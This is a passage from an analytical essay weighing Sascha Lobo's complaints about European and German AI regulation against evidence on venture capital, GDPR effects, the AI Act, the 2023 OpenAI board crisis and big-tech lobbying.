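By autumn 2026 he was criticizing lawmakers for more than excessive caution, saying on Ronzheimer's podcast that they had deliberately put obstacles in the way of young companies and partly treat regulation as a product in its own right, WinFuture reports. He named overregulation, European digital policy and German data protection rules as burdens, along with the hostility to business that successful founders often face.

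The remark about regulation as a product has some support from Gabriele Mazzini, the main author of the Commission's draft of the AI Act. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* quotes him as saying in September 2025 that solid laws don't come about "under the influence of alarmism and time pressure". Some of that alarm came from warnings Lobo distrusts, such as the pause letter, which appeared while the European Parliament was still working on its version of the Act.

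But "deliberately" goes too far. A law can burden start-ups without anyone intending it, and the German government has at least tried to limit the damage, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to obstruct young companies. The law professor Philipp Hacker, speaking to the Science Media Center, criticised parts of Germany's draft law implementing the Act but praised its aim of keeping bureaucracy low and its plan to give companies a single contact point at the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator.

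### Money, research and schools

Lobo calls Germany the "Nichtschwimmerbecken der Welt", the world's non-swimmers' pool. He says wealthy investors put 97% of their capital into property instead of riskier new technology.

That figure is almost certainly wrong. Property makes up somewhat more than half of German households' wealth, and the very rich hold much of theirs in companies. Dieter Schwarz, usually ranked as the richest German, owes his fortune to the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. Lobo should know this example, because he hosts *Tech, AI & Butterflies*, a podcast made with Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of Schwarz's group. In 2025 the group announced a planned 11-billion-euro data centre in Brandenburg. Lobo may have meant something narrower, such as new investments by rich people, but WinFuture gives no source for the number.

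The complaint behind it is sound. Venture capital, the money investors put into young companies in return for a share of them, came to roughly 0.2% of Germany's economic output in 2024, against about 0.7% in the United States. In DW's *AI* (2026), the economist Philippe Aghion, a Nobel laureate who studies how new industries replace old ones, also recommends more venture capital and better research funding.

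Lobo says Germany's AI research ranks among the world's top three in some areas, but that the country has failed for decades to keep skilled people and persuade them to found companies. Nobody can refute the ranking without knowing which areas he means. It is plausible for a few specialities, though the United States and China are far ahead overall.

Image generation is a good test of Lobo's account. Researchers in Munich and Heidelberg developed latent diffusion, the method behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, but a London company, Stability AI, became famous for it in 2022. Several of the researchers later founded Black Forest Labs in Freiburg, which investors valued at 3.25 billion dollars in late 2025. Much of its funding came from America. As Lobo says, the science was excellent and German capital was largely missing. Yet the company grew under the German data protection rules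 that he blames, which suggests that money was the bigger obstacle.

His comparison with Chinese schools is weaker, since AI was still optional there in 2018. His comments to bidt about education are more useful. He said Germany does fairly well at teaching AI to highly educated people who already know the technology, but badly with everyone else. He wanted new training for the vast majority of workers, perhaps in an AI adult education centre, and thought this would also ease the shortage of skilled staff.

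The AI Act contains a small version of this. Since February 2025, companies that use AI have had to ensure their staff understand it well enough. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed moving that responsibility from companies to governments, to reduce bureaucracy. In this case at least, lighter regulation would remove something Lobo has asked for.

### The case for the rules

Defenders of the Act reject the idea that Europe regulates because it can't innovate. Johannes Caspar, formerly Hamburg's data protection commissioner, saw no reason to mock the EU as a "regulatory world champion", according to Table.Media's *AI Regulation in the EU* (2023). He thought clear rules were even more important because AI divides society. In a University of Cologne profile of the legal scholar Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann, Voelkel describes Brussels as turning from a "regulatory monster into an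 export success".

An essay on Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law site, makes a better argument by pointing out that the harm AI does to individuals is hard to see and harder to prove. Suppose hiring software marks down a woman because she worked part-time for some years. She receives a polite rejection and never learns the reason. If no law covers the case, she can't sue, no court rules on it, and the lack of rulings looks like evidence that nobody needed a law. The logs and documents that the Act requires can break this circle. The start-up that wrote the software has to pay for them, but they may be the only evidence the applicant ever has.

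Data protection law has also done more to counter the surveillance that upset Lobo in 2013 than almost anything else in Europe. After Snowden's disclosures, the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems used it to bring two cases. In 2015 and 2020, the European Court of Justice struck down two agreements that let companies send Europeans' data to the United States, because American agencies could access it too easily. Lobo's complaint about German data protection rules would be stronger if he said which ones he would give up.

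Europe was also behind in AI before the AI Act. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. The Act's duties for such models did not begin until August 2025. Companies may have held back because they saw the law coming, but that can't explain much of a gap this large.

The evidence on data protection supports Lobo better. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janßen and colleagues, studied about four million apps in Google's store and found that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, drove out about a third of them, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps were probably no great loss, and a few may have depended on data they should never have collected. Still, Lobo is right that having to understand a long law before releasing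 a first product is a real problem for a small developer.

Csernatoni (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, wants Europe to invest more and build its own digital infrastructure, but warns that Europe's turn towards deregulation weakens democratic oversight. Lobo could accept most of that programme. More venture capital and better training don't require a weaker AI Act, and he would have a stronger case if he argued for them separately from loosening the rules.

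### OpenAI and the power of American companies

Events at OpenAI in November 2023 showed how weak a company's internal rules can be. A non-profit board controlled the company and was supposed to put humanity's interests before those of investors. On 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to him and his staff, and nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) compared the affair to an episode of the satirical series *Silicon Valley*. DW's *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI* (2023) described him as "wielding more power than ever before".

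The day after the dismissal, news came out that Germany, France and Italy wanted codes of conduct for such companies. A code of conduct works only if somebody inside the company can enforce it even when doing so costs the company money. OpenAI's board tried to overrule the chief executive and lost to the investors and staff. Anyone who distrusts AI companies as much as Lobo does has good reason to prefer a law that outsiders enforce.

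Lobo and Ronzheimer also discussed the growing power of American technology companies, but WinFuture doesn't report what Lobo concluded. Given his older criticism of platform capitalism, he is unlikely to trust these companies to restrain themselves. Others who share his suspicion want more regulation. In *Verantwortungslose KI-Panik* (2026) ("Irresponsible AI panic"), a comment for the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, Rudl complains much as Lobo does that technology companies set the terms of the debate about AI's dangers, and concludes that they must finally take real responsibility for what they have released.

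Lighter rules can sometimes weaken the largest technology companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* that websites used 15% fewer outside technology providers just after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect. Small providers lost the most, and Google gained market share. A large company spends only a small share of its revenue on compliance, and can also pay lobbyists to influence the next law. The major American technology companies now spend a record amount on lobbying in Brussels, according to an analysis by the campaign group LobbyControl, reported in heise online's *On Monopolies, Media Power, and Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty*.

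But the rules for general-purpose models help start-ups. A start-up that builds a hiring tool on OpenAI's model can't test the training data itself, so it needs OpenAI to tell it what the model can and can't do. Under the codes of conduct that Germany wanted in 2023, OpenAI would also have had to describe its models, but at first it would have faced no penalty for leaving things out. The start-up might then have had to answer for a product it couldn't judge. The EU's Digital Markets Act is an even clearer example. It forbids the largest platforms from favouring their own services over competitors', and it doesn't apply to start-ups. When Lobo lists "European digital policy" among the burdens on young companies, he includes a law that is meant to protect them from the companies he worries about.

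Lobo's favourite precedent, the German economic miracle, suggests a way out. He told bidt that AI needs something similar, and that everything would then fall into place "without anyone having to do anything". The original miracle required government action. Ludwig Erhard, then in charge of economic policy in the western occupation zones, lifted most price controls in 1948, a step a critic of overregulation would welcome. As West Germany's economics minister, he then spent years fighting industry for a law against cartels, which took effect in 1958.
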